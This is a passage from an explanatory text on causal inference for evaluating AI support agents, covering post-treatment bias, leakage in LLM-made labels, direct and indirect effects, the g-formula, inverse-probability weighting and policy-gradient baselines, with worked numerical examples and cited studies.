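| 1 | none | 1.8 stars (300 conversations) | |
| 2 | 2.6 stars (300) | 2.6 stars (400) | 0 |
| 3 | 3.4 stars (400) | 3.4 stars (300) | 0 |
| 4 | 4.2 stars (300) | none | |
| All | 3.4 stars | 2.6 stars | −0.8 |

The new version lowers the company's rating by 0.8 stars, but an analyst who compares customers with equal final moods finds no harm. Final mood is a mediator here, as conversation length was.

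In the second case, customers rate the company according to how they felt when they arrived, and nothing in the chat changes their rating.

| Mood at the end | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2.6 stars (300 conversations) | |
| 2 | 2.6 stars (300) | 3.4 stars (400) | +0.8 |
| 3 | 3.4 stars (400) | 4.2 stars (300) | +0.8 |
| 4 | 4.2 stars (300) | none | |
| All | 3.4 stars | 3.4 stars | 0 |

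The version has no effect on ratings, yet the adjusted estimate is +0.8. A customer who leaves the new version at 3 arrived at 4, while one who leaves the old version at 3 arrived at 3. The analyst is comparing people who started out happier with people who started out less happy, and gives the agent credit for the difference. Final mood is now a collider:

version → mood at the end ← mood on arrival → rating

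In both cases the adjusted estimate is 0.8 stars too high, which follows from the regression identity with a slope of 0.8 and a drop of one point. Real customers probably fall between the two cases. Other things also affect final mood, which usually makes the slope shallower and the error smaller. If they accounted for half the variation in final mood within each version, the second case would give +0.4 instead of +0.8. Adjusting for mood on arrival gives the right answer in both cases.

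### Traits that seem fixed

A conversation can change a user's interest, patience and technical confidence as well as their mood, but analysts may worry less about when they measure these traits because they seem more stable. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a civics class meant to raise voter turnout, with students' interest in politics measured after the class. If the class works, the students who become interested are those who were ready to, and they tend to come from better-off families. The students who are still uninterested afterwards are the hardest to interest. Uninterested students who never took the class include many who would have become interested if they had, and as a group they may well vote more often than the uninterested students who took it. If so, a comparison of only uninterested students would make the class appear to reduce turnout.

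A company can record a customer's age or contract start date before or after a chat, because the chat cannot change them. But a chat can change how patient a customer claims to be or how much they trust chatbots, so it matters when the company measures those traits.

A record of an early state can also be made much later. Hospitals may finalise a patient's diagnosis code only after discharge, even though the diagnosis seems to be a fact about the patient on admission. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) cites a review by Ramadan and colleagues of 92 studies that predicted patient outcomes during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 (40.2%) used diagnosis codes finalised only after discharge. These studies predicted outcomes rather than estimating effects, but the mistake about timing is the same.

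### Labels read from finished transcripts

Instead of asking customers, a company can have a language model read each finished transcript and label the difficulty of the task, the customer's expertise or the customer's politeness. The agent's replies then affect the label. *Conceptualizing Treatment Leakage in Text-based Causal Inference* (2022) defines *treatment leakage* as text that still depends on the treatment among cases with the same underlying confounder. The treatment may affect particular passages or the tone of the whole document.

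The company's classifier made this mistake when it graded hard tasks as easy because the new version had handled them smoothly. A warmer tone can cause the same error in a labelling model. Suppose half of each version's 1,000 customers are polite and give 4.2 stars, the other half are curt and give 3.2, and the choice of version affects neither manners nor ratings. The new version writes more warmly, which leads the labelling model to class 100 of its curt customers as polite. The new version's "polite" group then averages 4.03 stars, while its "curt" group still averages 3.2. When these averages are weighted by the overall share of each label, the new version looks 0.09 stars worse than the old one.

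In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) come close to measuring such a leak. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge users' expertise in 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations, once from the user's messages alone and once from the agent's messages alone. It rated the user as more expert from the agent's messages in 57.4% of conversations and less expert in 4.2%. The label therefore depended on whose messages it read in more than three-fifths of conversations. The study covers only one service, so we can't tell from it how much changing the agent would change the label.

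Deleting the agent's messages would not remove its influence on the user's label, because users respond to what they read. Palta and colleagues based the label on all of the user's messages, including those written after a reply. A customer who has just learned a technical term from the agent may use it and look more expert. A poor answer may also lead a knowledgeable user to correct it, revealing expertise that a good answer would have left hidden. This could partly explain why Palta and colleagues found lower satisfaction where users seemed more expert than the agent. They describe their results as correlational.

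Telling the labelling model to ignore the agent's replies is probably not a reliable fix either. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), adding an irrelevant line to the prompt, saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model, shifted the language model's labels by 12–13 percentage points. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that seeing an earlier evaluation of a text influenced language models' own scores, and that an explicit warning did not reduce the effect in the one combination of model and task tested. Neither experiment used chat transcripts.

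A company could measure how much the conversation with its agent affects its mood labels by adapting a design from Jhang (2026), *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. In separate calls, Jhang had models estimate the chance of an event from a description of the situation alone, from the description and the outcome, and from both with an instruction to set the outcome aside. The company would label each customer from the first message alone, from the full transcript, and from the full transcript with an instruction to ignore everything after the first message. Some labels will change because more text gives better information. If they change more for customers who talked to one version of the agent than for those who talked to the other, the agent is affecting the labels.

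Some analysts adjust for an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the content of a text, instead of named labels. An embedding of the full transcript can be worse than a label because it also captures the agent's style. *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) studies documents that contain both the treatment and the things to adjust for, such as product reviews in which "loved" or "hated" is the treatment and the type of product is a confounder. It proves that if the best possible classifier guesses the treatment from the embedding with error rate R, then at most a share R/α of documents have a chance of treatment between α and 1 − α, given their embeddings. If the version can be guessed from the company's embeddings with 1% error, at most 10% of conversations have between a 10% and a 90% chance of coming from the new version. Hardly any conversation then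 has a counterpart from the other version with a similar embedding, even though the versions were assigned by coin flip.

### Labelling only the earlier text

Neubrander and colleagues mask the words that define the treatment before they compute the embedding, which reduced bias in their simulations. In a conversation log, the turns are in order, so the analyst can simply cut the text just before the treatment. To judge the agent's version, the analyst should give the labelling model only what the customer wrote before the agent's first message. To judge the reply at turn 4, the analyst can give it turns 1 to 3. The same conversation can therefore need two difficulty labels.

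Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, follows this rule when estimating whether users leave after a chatbot refuses a request. Because chatbots choose their words partly at random, the same model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers nearly identical first messages. The treatment is whether the first reply is a refusal, and the outcome is whether the user writes again. The covariates are an embedding of the user's first message and a score for that message's risk. Kireyev also used this score to select the conversations, so the selection could not depend on the reply. For seven of the 13 combinations of model and data set with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user wrote again by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. Kireyev does not analyse later turns, because by then the conversations have different histories.

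Even carefully timed covariates may be insufficient. Kireyev acknowledges that the embedding might miss wording meant to trick the model into complying. If people who write that way are also more persistent, the estimate would still be biased.

Labels taken from early text can also be wrong. In *QuantumBench* (2025), GPT-5 rated physics questions as harder than human experts did. If a labeller rates every task one level too high, the error does no damage, because the analyst still compares tasks of similar difficulty. Random errors leave some hard tasks among the easy ones. In a randomised trial this only reduces precision, but without randomisation it leaves part of the confounding in place. Many first messages will also contain little more than "hello". The analyst can put these in a separate category, which is still exogenous.

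### Asking about mood first

The company could ask customers how they feel before the chat begins, but the question may affect how they experience the chat. A customer who has just clicked "annoyed" may pay more attention to the agent's failings. Fresh and Shin note that what people say can shape their later attitudes, partly because they like to be consistent. If the question appears inside the chat, the agent will also see the answer and may respond to it.

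Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, weigh this *priming bias* against the bias from asking late. They focus on how a treatment's effect differs between two kinds of people. For the company, this might be whether the new version helps annoyed customers more than calm ones. Let Y* be 1 if a customer whom nobody asked about mood beforehand ends up satisfied, and 0 otherwise. Let M* be the mood the customer would report before the chat. Then

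τ(m) = E[Y*(new) − Y*(old) | M* = m]

δ = τ(annoyed) − τ(calm)

Asking first reveals M* but may alter satisfaction. Asking afterwards leaves satisfaction alone but may not recover M*. No customer can supply both.

| When the company asks | Average effect of the version | What the data show about δ without further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Priming may distort it | Nothing: δ may lie anywhere from −2 to +2 |
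| After the chat | Unbiased | Bounds never narrower than −1 to +1 |
| Before or after, by coin toss | Unbiased among those asked afterwards | The sign remains unknown |

These bounds narrow if we assume that asking first can push satisfaction in only one direction and changes it for at most a share θ of customers. Then δ lies within 2θ of the estimate from customers asked first. Suppose that, among customers asked first, the new version raises satisfaction by 30 percentage points for annoyed customers and by 5 for calm ones. The estimate of δ is then 0.25, so δ is positive as long as asking first changes satisfaction for fewer than 12.5% of customers.

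For customers asked afterwards, Blackwell and colleagues consider two assumptions: that the control condition leaves the trait unchanged, and that the treatment moves it in only one direction. The bounds on δ are then at most

(share annoyed after new − share annoyed after old) / (p × (1 − p))

wide, where p is the share annoyed after the old version. With shares of 50% and 40%, the width can reach 0.1 / 0.24 = 0.42, or 42 percentage points. In a support chat, the first assumption is hard to defend because the control condition is also an agent, and the old version can annoy or calm people too.

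Blackwell and colleagues applied the method to a survey experiment that Horowitz and Klaus published in 2020. Voters in Kenya's Rift Valley heard a candidate's speech that either raised the issue of land or did not. Horowitz and Klaus expected the land appeal to work better on people who felt insecure about their land. They randomised whether the question about land security came before or after the speech. In the simple estimates, the appeal's effect was 25 to 50 percentage points larger among people who felt insecure about their land.

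That finding was fragile, especially for those asked afterwards. Leaving sampling error aside, the bounds for that group excluded zero only if late questioning changed the reported security of fewer than about 7% of respondents. At 12%, which Blackwell and colleagues think might be reasonable, the bounds ran from −1.02 to +1.14. For those asked first, the bounds included zero only if priming affected at least about 20% of respondents. With sampling error included, neither group's interval excluded zero, even under the most favourable assumption.

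The evidence on priming is fairly reassuring. Blackwell and colleagues cite an experiment by Albertson and Jessee in which the position of the question made little difference, and several by Sheagley and Clifford in which asking just before the treatment gave about the same results as asking in an earlier survey. But these were political surveys, and a customer whose connection is down may react differently to a question about mood.

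The company can find out by randomising the timing as well as the version, with 5,000 customers in each of the four groups. The results might look like this.

| When the company asks | Annoyed, old version | Annoyed, new version | Satisfied, old version | Satisfied, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 40% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| After the chat | 45% | 30% | 50% | 62% |

The new version raises satisfaction by 12 points among customers asked afterwards but by only 8 among those asked first. The gap of 4 points is nearly three standard errors, so asking first probably changes the effect. The table also shows that the old version worsens mood and the new one improves it. Even if the shares of annoyed customers had all been 40%, the company couldn't conclude that mood was unaffected, because some customers might have cheered up while as many others became annoyed.

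Blackwell and colleagues recommend measuring such traits indirectly or well in advance where possible. The company could use a survey from the previous month, or count how often each customer phoned in the week before the chat. It could also label the tone of the first message, which again requires no question. This avoids both biases but introduces some labelling error.

### A covariate from the earliest response

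In *Tailored to you*, a study of personalised chatbots, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that had no information about them, summaries of their earlier conversations, or their answers to a long intake survey. The researchers then repeated their analyses controlling for how often each person used AI chatbots, a covariate "taken from each participant's earliest response".

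That phrase leaves unclear whether the response came before the treatment, but the questionnaire lists the question among those asked only at baseline, before the first session, so the assigned chatbot could not have changed the answer. An answer given on day five might have been affected, if a chatbot that remembered people had changed how much they used other chatbots. Adding the covariate made little difference, and no effect of personalisation gained or lost significance at the 5% level. But because the answer describes habits before the study, it can't show how much participants used other chatbots during those five days.

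Another question in the same study lacked a baseline, as did the dependence scores in the trial by Fang and colleagues. Participants rated whether they would act on the chatbot's advice on a seven-point scale, but only after each session. After the first session, people whose chatbot had their survey answers already scored 0.39 points lower than the control group. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, to roughly 0.19 points on day five. Akbulut and colleagues rightly treated the first-day answers as outcomes. If each extra point on day one was associated with half a point more on day five, adjusting for the first-day answers would have hidden the whole day-five difference.

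## When a consequence of the agent may be held fixed

An analyst who wants the total effect of an agent should leave the agent's consequences out of the model, but some questions are about the direct effect. For example, a company about to cap every chat at eight turns wants to know how versions of its agent compare at that length. A developer who suspects that raters reward length regardless of content wants to know whether a reply is better apart from being longer. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) treats controlling for the mediator as legitimate in such cases. It also gives a case in which collider bias makes this control bad even for estimating the direct effect. Most conversations probably fit that case.

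### Controlled and natural direct effects

Let Y(v, m) be the stars a customer would give with version v if the mediator had the value m, and let M(v) be the value that the mediator would take with version v. Statisticians distinguish two direct effects:

controlled direct effect at m = E[Y(new, m) − Y(old, m)]

natural direct effect = E[Y(new, M(old)) − Y(old, M(old))]

The *controlled* direct effect compares the versions with the mediator set to the same value m for every customer, for example by a rule about chat length. The *natural* direct effect compares them with each customer's mediator held at the value it would have had under the old version.

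The two can differ. Suppose the broadband company's problems are all equally hard and nothing else affects both resolution and rating. The new version resolves more problems and is kinder when it fails.

| Outcome of the chat | Old version | New version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 3.0 stars (500 conversations) | 3.4 stars (250) | +0.4 |
| Resolved | 4.0 stars (500) | 4.0 stars (750) | 0 |
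| All | 3.5 stars | 3.85 stars | +0.35 |

The controlled direct effect is 0.4 stars if every problem stays unresolved and zero if every problem gets resolved. The natural direct effect averages these two values over the old version's outcomes, half resolved and half unresolved, which gives 0.2. The remaining 0.15 of the total effect is the *natural indirect effect*, which comes from the 250 extra resolutions, each worth 0.6 stars with the new version. A regression of stars on version and resolution, with a single coefficient for version, gives 0.14, which matches none of these effects.

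Natural effects suit questions about what would happen if a causal path were removed. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives the example of a policymaker who wants to reduce a gender gap in hiring. Gender may affect hiring directly, through employers' prejudice, or indirectly, through differences in qualifications. Gender-blind hiring would remove the direct path, and educational reform would remove the indirect one. Neither policy would fix all applicants' qualifications at the same level.

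### What each effect requires

Randomizing the version is not enough to estimate either effect, because it does not randomize the mediator. In Pearl's example, an educational programme raises exam scores partly by leading students to do more homework. If motivated students do more homework and would score well anyway, comparing students who did equal amounts does not separate the effect of homework from that of motivation.

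For the controlled direct effect, the analyst therefore needs a record of every common cause of the mediator and the rating. *Some Doubly and Multiply Robust Estimators of Controlled Direct Effects* (2020) writes this condition as

Y(a, m) ⊥ M | X, A, Z

where A is the treatment, X stands for covariates from before the treatment and Z for common causes that arise after it. The treatment may have changed Z. The other conditions are the ones that single replies also had to meet: an unconfounded treatment, consistency, and some chance of each value of the mediator in every kind of case. Consistency deserves a second look here. A chat that ends naturally after eight turns is not the same as one that the software cuts off at eight, and a log without a cap contains only the first kind.

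Unless the analyst adds further assumptions about how the variables behave, estimating the natural direct effect requires the stronger assumption that no common cause of the mediator and the rating is a consequence of the treatment, whether or not the log records it. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto call this an important limitation in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), because the assumption isn't credible in many applications.

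Frustration shows why, because the version influences it and it can both lengthen a chat and lower the rating. To compute Y(new, M(old)), we would need to know how long a customer's chat would be with the frustration the old version causes, and how the same customer would rate a chat of that length with the frustration the new version causes. No customer experiences the frustration from both versions. Even an experiment that randomises both the version and the length cannot generally measure a natural effect. Pearl recounts that researchers ignored natural effects for nine years after James Robins and Sander Greenland noted this in 1992, and that interest revived only when he found conditions under which they could be estimated.

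*Identification and estimation of causal mechanisms in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2025) suggests how much such a common cause can matter. It reanalyzed a trial whose earlier analysis had assumed that the treatment affected no common causes of the mediator and the outcome. Households' health check-ups were a plausible exception, since the treatment may have affected them and they were related to both. Adjusting for check-ups lowered the estimated indirect effect and raised the direct one, while the total effect stayed about the same. The method relies on extra assumptions, so the new split isn't certain either.

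The earlier task-resolution example is easier because the only common cause is task difficulty, which no version of the agent could change. Adjusting for both difficulty and resolution gives an estimate of 0, which is the correct direct effect. The total effect is still +0.25.

### Sequential g-estimation

When the agent's version affects a common cause of the mediator and the rating, no single standard regression gives the controlled direct effect. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) brought a solution, *sequential g-estimation*, from biostatistics to political science in *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias*.

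Suppose the company wants to know how much better its new version would be than the old one if every chat lasted eight turns. It randomly assigns 1,000 customers to each version. Early in the chat, the old version frustrates 80% of its customers and the new one frustrates 20%. Chats last an average of seven turns with calm customers and twelve with frustrated ones. Within each group, half the chats are two turns shorter than that group's average and half are two turns longer, for reasons unrelated to ratings. Each turn lowers a customer's rating by 0.1 stars, frustration lowers it by 0.5, and the new version's clearer explanations raise it by 0.2.

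With chat length held fixed, the new version gains 0.2 stars from its explanations and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 stars from frustrating fewer people, so the controlled direct effect is 0.5 stars. The total effect is 0.8 stars because the new version also shortens the average chat from eleven turns to eight.

| Analysis | Estimated difference |
|---|---|
| Mean ratings compared | +0.8 |
| Regression on version and length | +0.35 |
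| Regression on version, length and frustration | +0.2 |
| Sequential g-estimation | +0.5 |

Frustrated customers have long chats, so leaving frustration out of the regression makes long chats look worse than they are. The regression then estimates that each turn lowers the rating by 0.15 stars instead of 0.1, and it attributes too much of the new version's advantage to brevity. Controlling for frustration corrects the estimate for each turn but removes the benefit of frustrating fewer people from the new version's estimated effect.

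Sequential g-estimation uses frustration for the first job and then drops it:

1. Regress the rating on version, length, frustration and any covariates from before the chat. Keep only the slope on length, which is −0.1.
2. Use that slope to work out what each customer would have given after eight turns. A customer whose chat lasted twelve turns gets 0.4 stars back, and one whose chat lasted five turns loses 0.3. The mean rating rises from 3.5 to 3.8 for the old version and stays at 4.3 for the new one.
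3. Regress these altered ratings on the version and the covariates from before the chat, without length or frustration. The coefficient on version is 0.5.

The standard error printed at the third step is wrong, because the software treats the slope from the first step as known. Acharya and colleagues derive a formula that accounts for the uncertainty in that slope. Analysts can also resample the customers many times and repeat all three steps on each sample.

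The method still depends on a record of the common causes of chat length and rating. If hard faults make chats long and ratings low, but the log doesn't record them, the slope in step 1 is wrong and so are the results of the later steps. Acharya and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity analysis that shows how the answer changes as the unrecorded confounding gets stronger.

Step 2 also assumes that an extra turn has the same effect on calm and frustrated customers. Regression-with-residuals, an alternative from Zhou and Wodtke (2018), can drop this assumption. It subtracts the version's average frustration from each customer's frustration. In the example, a single regression on version, length and this difference gives 0.5, because the version's coefficient now includes the effect of the average gap in frustration between the versions.

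Acharya and colleagues use sequential g-estimation to study how historical plough use affects women's participation in politics today. Ploughs may also have made countries richer, and wealth may help women into politics, so the effect through income could offset the direct effect. In the data supplied with their software, going from no traditional plough use to universal use lowers women's share of political positions by 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.1. With national income held at its average, the fall is 4.8 points, with a standard error of 2.3. The direct effect looks larger than the total effect, but it is just over two standard errors from zero, and the control variables, such as past wars and communist rule, may not include everything that affects both income and women's political careers.

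An effect is also "direct" only relative to the variables held fixed. In the chat example, fixing length closes only the path through length, and 0.3 of the 0.5 stars still run through frustration. Acharya and colleagues see ruling out rival explanations as the method's main use. If an effect remains with length fixed, length can't explain the whole effect, but something else the agent changes may.

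### Better apart from being longer

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) is a well-known attempt to hold length fixed when judging language models. On the original AlpacaEval leaderboard, a GPT-4 model compared each entrant's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. This judge favored long answers. Against its own standard answers, the baseline model won only 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise, but 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper describes length as an undesirable mediator and aims to estimate a direct effect. It fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then predicts the win rate with the length term set to zero. The baseline model's range narrowed to 41.9–51.6%, and the leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena,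 where people vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The direct effect is a sensible target if the judge's bias toward length is a defect, but some longer answers are better because they contain more, and the adjustment can remove that advantage too. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length still moved one model's controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, and recommends tests that state a length limit in the instruction. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) objects that the method doesn't check positivity. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, its score at equal length is only an extrapolation from the regression curve. The paper suggests prompting such models for shorter or longer answers, which comes close to assigning the mediator by experiment.

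### A companion chatbot and a claimed mechanism

Researchers also estimate direct and indirect effects to explain how chatbots influence people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how much they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

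The researchers then looked for a mechanism. On day 1, they had measured each person's desire to connect with others. They later surveyed people on how much they *anthropomorphised* the chatbot or games (attributed human qualities such as feelings to them) and how much the activity had helped or harmed their social lives. The outcome was the size of that impact, whether helpful or harmful. They fitted a mediation model separately in each group and obtained these estimates.

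| Path | Chatbot | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Desire to connect → anthropomorphism | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Anthropomorphism → social impact | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Desire to connect → social impact, through anthropomorphism | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Desire to connect → social impact, by other paths | 0.13 | 0.16 |

Guingrich and Graziano conclude that anthropomorphism is a key part of how chatbots affect people's social lives, and that this holds only for the chatbot. The model's assumptions don't support so firm a conclusion.

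Although the study was a randomised trial, these estimates don't use the randomisation. The "treatment" in the model is the desire to connect, which nobody assigned, and the chatbot column describes differences among the 78 people who used Replika. The researchers did measure the desire to connect at the right time, before participants knew which activity they would get. A later score would have been a post-treatment variable, and by day 7 the chatbot group reported a stronger desire to connect than the other group (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale).

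Common causes of the mediator and the outcome are a bigger problem. Guingrich and Graziano mention no covariates in the mediation model, but in a separate analysis they found that favourable attitudes to AI on day 1 predicted anthropomorphism. People who are enthusiastic about AI may also be more inclined to believe that a chatbot has helped them. The surveys also measured anthropomorphism and social impact on the same days, so feeling helped could instead lead people to see the chatbot as human.

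People who saw more of a mind in a crossword or a word puzzle also reported a larger social impact, and the slope was almost the same as for the chatbot. It seems unlikely that a crossword affects friendships by appearing conscious. A habit of giving emphatic answers on questionnaires would explain both slopes, because the outcome measures how far an answer is from neutral.

The two groups differ in the first link. The reported p-values imply that the gap between 0.54 and 0.08 is at least about two standard errors, so people who want company probably do see Replika, but not word games, as more human. It remains unclear whether this changes their relationships. Adjusting for the attitudes recorded on day 1 would help. A better test would randomise how human the chatbot seems, for instance by varying whether it talks about having feelings, and compare people's social lives afterwards. This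 would estimate a total effect without a mediation model.

### One variable in two roles

Frustration at turn 3 mediated the effect of the agent's version and confounded the effect of the reply at turn 4. Such a variable is a problem when the company wants to judge two of the agent's choices together.

Suppose we flip a coin to choose whether the broadband agent's first reply is warm or plain, and 1,000 customers get each kind. A warm reply lowers the chance that the customer is frustrated at turn 3 from 0.6 to 0.2. At turn 4, the agent offers a call from an engineer with probability 0.8 if the customer is frustrated and 0.2 if the customer is calm. The rating is 4.5 stars, minus 1.0 if the customer is frustrated, plus 0.3 if the agent offers a call.

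| First reply | Customer at turn 3 | Call offered | No call offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Frustrated | 3.8 stars (160 conversations) | 3.5 stars (40) |
| Warm | Calm | 4.8 stars (160) | 4.5 stars (640) |
| Plain | Frustrated | 3.8 stars (480) | 3.5 stars (120) |
| Plain | Calm | 4.8 stars (80) | 4.5 stars (320) |

The company asks how much ratings would rise if the agent always did both things rather than neither. Under the rules above, the average rating is 4.5 − 0.2 + 0.3 = 4.6 stars with both and 4.5 − 0.6 = 3.9 stars with neither, so doing both raises the average by 0.70 stars.

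An analyst with only the log might compare the 320 customers who got both with the 440 who got neither. The first group averages 4.30 stars and the second 4.23, a difference of just 0.07. Half of the first group is frustrated, compared with 27% of the second, because the agent offers calls mainly to frustrated people.

If the analyst compares only customers in the same mood, the difference is 0.30 in both rows, which is the effect of the call alone. The warm reply adds 0.40 stars only by preventing frustration, so holding frustration fixed removes that entire effect.

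*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that adjusting for such a variable can also introduce collider bias. That would happen here if some customers were naturally short-tempered, and so both easier to frustrate and harsher in their ratings.

### The g-formula

James Robins developed methods for this problem in the 1980s. The *g-formula* takes the ratings separately for frustrated and calm customers, as ordinary adjustment does, but then averages them using the share of frustrated customers that each first reply would produce:

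E[Y(w, s)] = Σ E[Y | W = w, F = f, S = s] × P(F = f | W = w), summed over f

W is the first reply, F is frustration and S is the second action. For a warm reply and a call, the formula gives

3.8 × 0.2 + 4.8 × 0.8 = 4.60 stars

and for neither,

3.5 × 0.6 + 4.5 × 0.4 = 3.90 stars.

The difference is 0.70. Ordinary adjustment gets 4.4 − 4.1 = 0.30 because it wrongly uses the overall share of frustrated customers, 0.4, as the second factor in the formula for both strategies.

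The same table can answer other questions. If engineers' calls are expensive, the company might offer them only to frustrated customers. After a warm reply, this rule would give 3.8 × 0.2 + 4.5 × 0.8 = 4.36 stars. That is 0.46 stars more than with neither warm replies nor calls, and only a fifth of customers would get the offer.

### Weighting by the chance of being treated that way

*Inverse-probability weighting* gives the same result. The analyst calculates how likely each customer was to get the actions the agent took, and weights the customer by the inverse of that probability. A calm customer who got a warm reply and a call had a 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 chance of getting both, and so counts as ten people.

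| Customers | Number | Chance of these actions | Weight | Weighted number | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply and call, frustrated | 160 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 400 | 3.8 |
| Warm reply and call, calm | 160 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 1,600 | 4.8 |
| Neither, frustrated | 120 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 10 | 1,200 | 3.5 |
| Neither, calm | 320 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 2.5 | 800 | 4.5 |

Each strategy now has 2,000 weighted customers, as if the agent had used it on everyone. Frustrated customers make up 20% of the first group and 60% of the second, the shares that the two first replies produce. The weighted averages are (400 × 3.8 + 1,600 × 4.8) / 2,000 = 4.60 and (1,200 × 3.5 + 800 × 4.5) / 2,000 = 3.90, so the difference is again 0.70.

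With other numbers, the naive analyses can hide the effect or reverse its sign. *Understanding Marginal Structural Models for Time-Varying Exposures* (Shinozaki and Suzuki, 2020) constructs a cohort of 15,000 people who may receive one treatment early and another later. Having both treatments lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 66% to 48%. In the raw data, the risk is 51% among people who had both and 39% among people who had neither, so the treatments appear harmful. Ordinary adjustment for the intermediate condition gives about 59% for both groups, so the treatments appear to have no effect. The g-formula and weighting both recover the true fall of 18 percentage points.

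### When the two methods fail

Both methods assume that the analyst has recorded everything that influenced the agent's second action and also affects the rating. Without a record of frustration, they can only return the raw difference of 0.07.

Errors in the recorded mood bias the estimate more than one might expect. Suppose a labelling model mislabels one customer in ten at random, marking some frustrated customers as calm and vice versa, while the agent still responds to their real mood. The g-formula and weighting then both give 0.46 stars instead of 0.70. This estimate misses some of the warm reply's benefit. It also understates the benefit of the call, because frustrated customers labelled calm are more likely to have been offered a call than the other customers in the same cell of the table.

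The methods also need positivity, and even a near violation can cause problems. If the agent offered a call to 99% of frustrated customers, only six frustrated customers would get neither action, and each would have to represent 200. A couple of unusual ratings could then change the estimate a lot.

A real log won't fit in a table of eight cells, because a choice between two actions at each of six turns already produces 64 possible sequences, and the histories consist of text. The analyst has to fit models instead. The g-formula requires models of how customers rate and of how their mood develops in response to the agent, whereas weighting requires a model of how the agent chooses its actions. A plausible mistake in a model can change the estimate. When Shinozaki and Suzuki weighted their cohort using a standard logistic model that left out one interaction between the early treatment and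 the intermediate condition, the estimated benefit fell from 18 to about 16 percentage points. *Doubly robust* methods combine both kinds of model and give the right answer if either is correct, but they don't correct for a common cause that nobody recorded.

Analysts often summarise many possible sequences with a *marginal structural model*, a simple equation for how the average outcome depends on the actions. The equation can be wrong even when the weights are right. In Shinozaki and Suzuki's cohort, the early treatment lowers the risk by 14 points and the later one by 4, but a model that assumes equal effects gives 9 points for each. A company relying on such a model might put as much effort into the offer at turn 4 as into the first reply.

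With an AI agent, the company can avoid the hardest part by randomising the second action too. If a fair coin decided the offer at turn 4, the plain difference between customers who got both actions and those who got neither would estimate 0.70, but half of the frustrated customers would get no offer. If the company finds that unacceptable, it can keep the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, provided that its software labels the mood, draws the offer at random using those probabilities, and stores both. It can then calculate the weights from the log. A wrong mood label would not bias the estimate, because the offer depends on the label and not on the customer's actual mood.

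## What happens when the adjusted rating becomes a training signal

When developers train an agent on badly adjusted ratings, they repeat the error with every update, and the agent's behaviour shifts toward whatever the adjustment overrates. This can be harder to undo than a manager's single bad decision based on a badly adjusted estimate, which the manager may later reverse. In training, adjustment usually means subtracting an expected reward from the reward the agent received. Researchers have proved which variables developers can safely use to calculate the expected reward.

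### The policy gradient and its baseline

In reinforcement learning, developers let an agent act, reward the results, and change the agent so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose the broadband company's agent sends reply a after history x with probability π(a | x), and adjustable numbers inside the agent, written θ, determine these probabilities. The *policy gradient* is the direction in which changing θ raises the average reward R fastest:

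gradient = E[R × ∇ log π(A | x)]

A is the reply the agent happened to send. The *score*, ∇ log π(A | x), is the direction of change in θ that makes that reply more likely. Training reinforces every sent reply that has a positive reward, even a poor one, but it reinforces better replies more strongly. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the poorer replies become less likely on balance.

These pushes vary a lot from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore subtract a *baseline* b(x), usually the average reward after history x, and multiply the score by the difference R − b(x), the *advantage*. A reply then becomes more likely only if it earned more than expected. On average the subtraction changes nothing, because

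E[b(x) × ∇ log π(A | x)] = b(x) × Σ π(a | x) ∇ log π(a | x) = b(x) × ∇ Σ π(a | x) = 0

The middle step uses ∇ log π = ∇π / π. The probabilities add up to one for every θ, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

The proof works only if b is the same for every reply the agent might have sent. Weber, Heess and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs*, state the general rule that a baseline is valid if it depends only on variables that do not descend from the action in the causal diagram.

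Some violations are mild. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, samples several replies to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. That average includes the reward of the reply being judged, so with eight replies the expected update shrinks by an eighth, but its direction doesn't change. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) trains a search agent and avoids even this by leaving each reply's own reward out of its baseline.

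### Skill, luck and information from later

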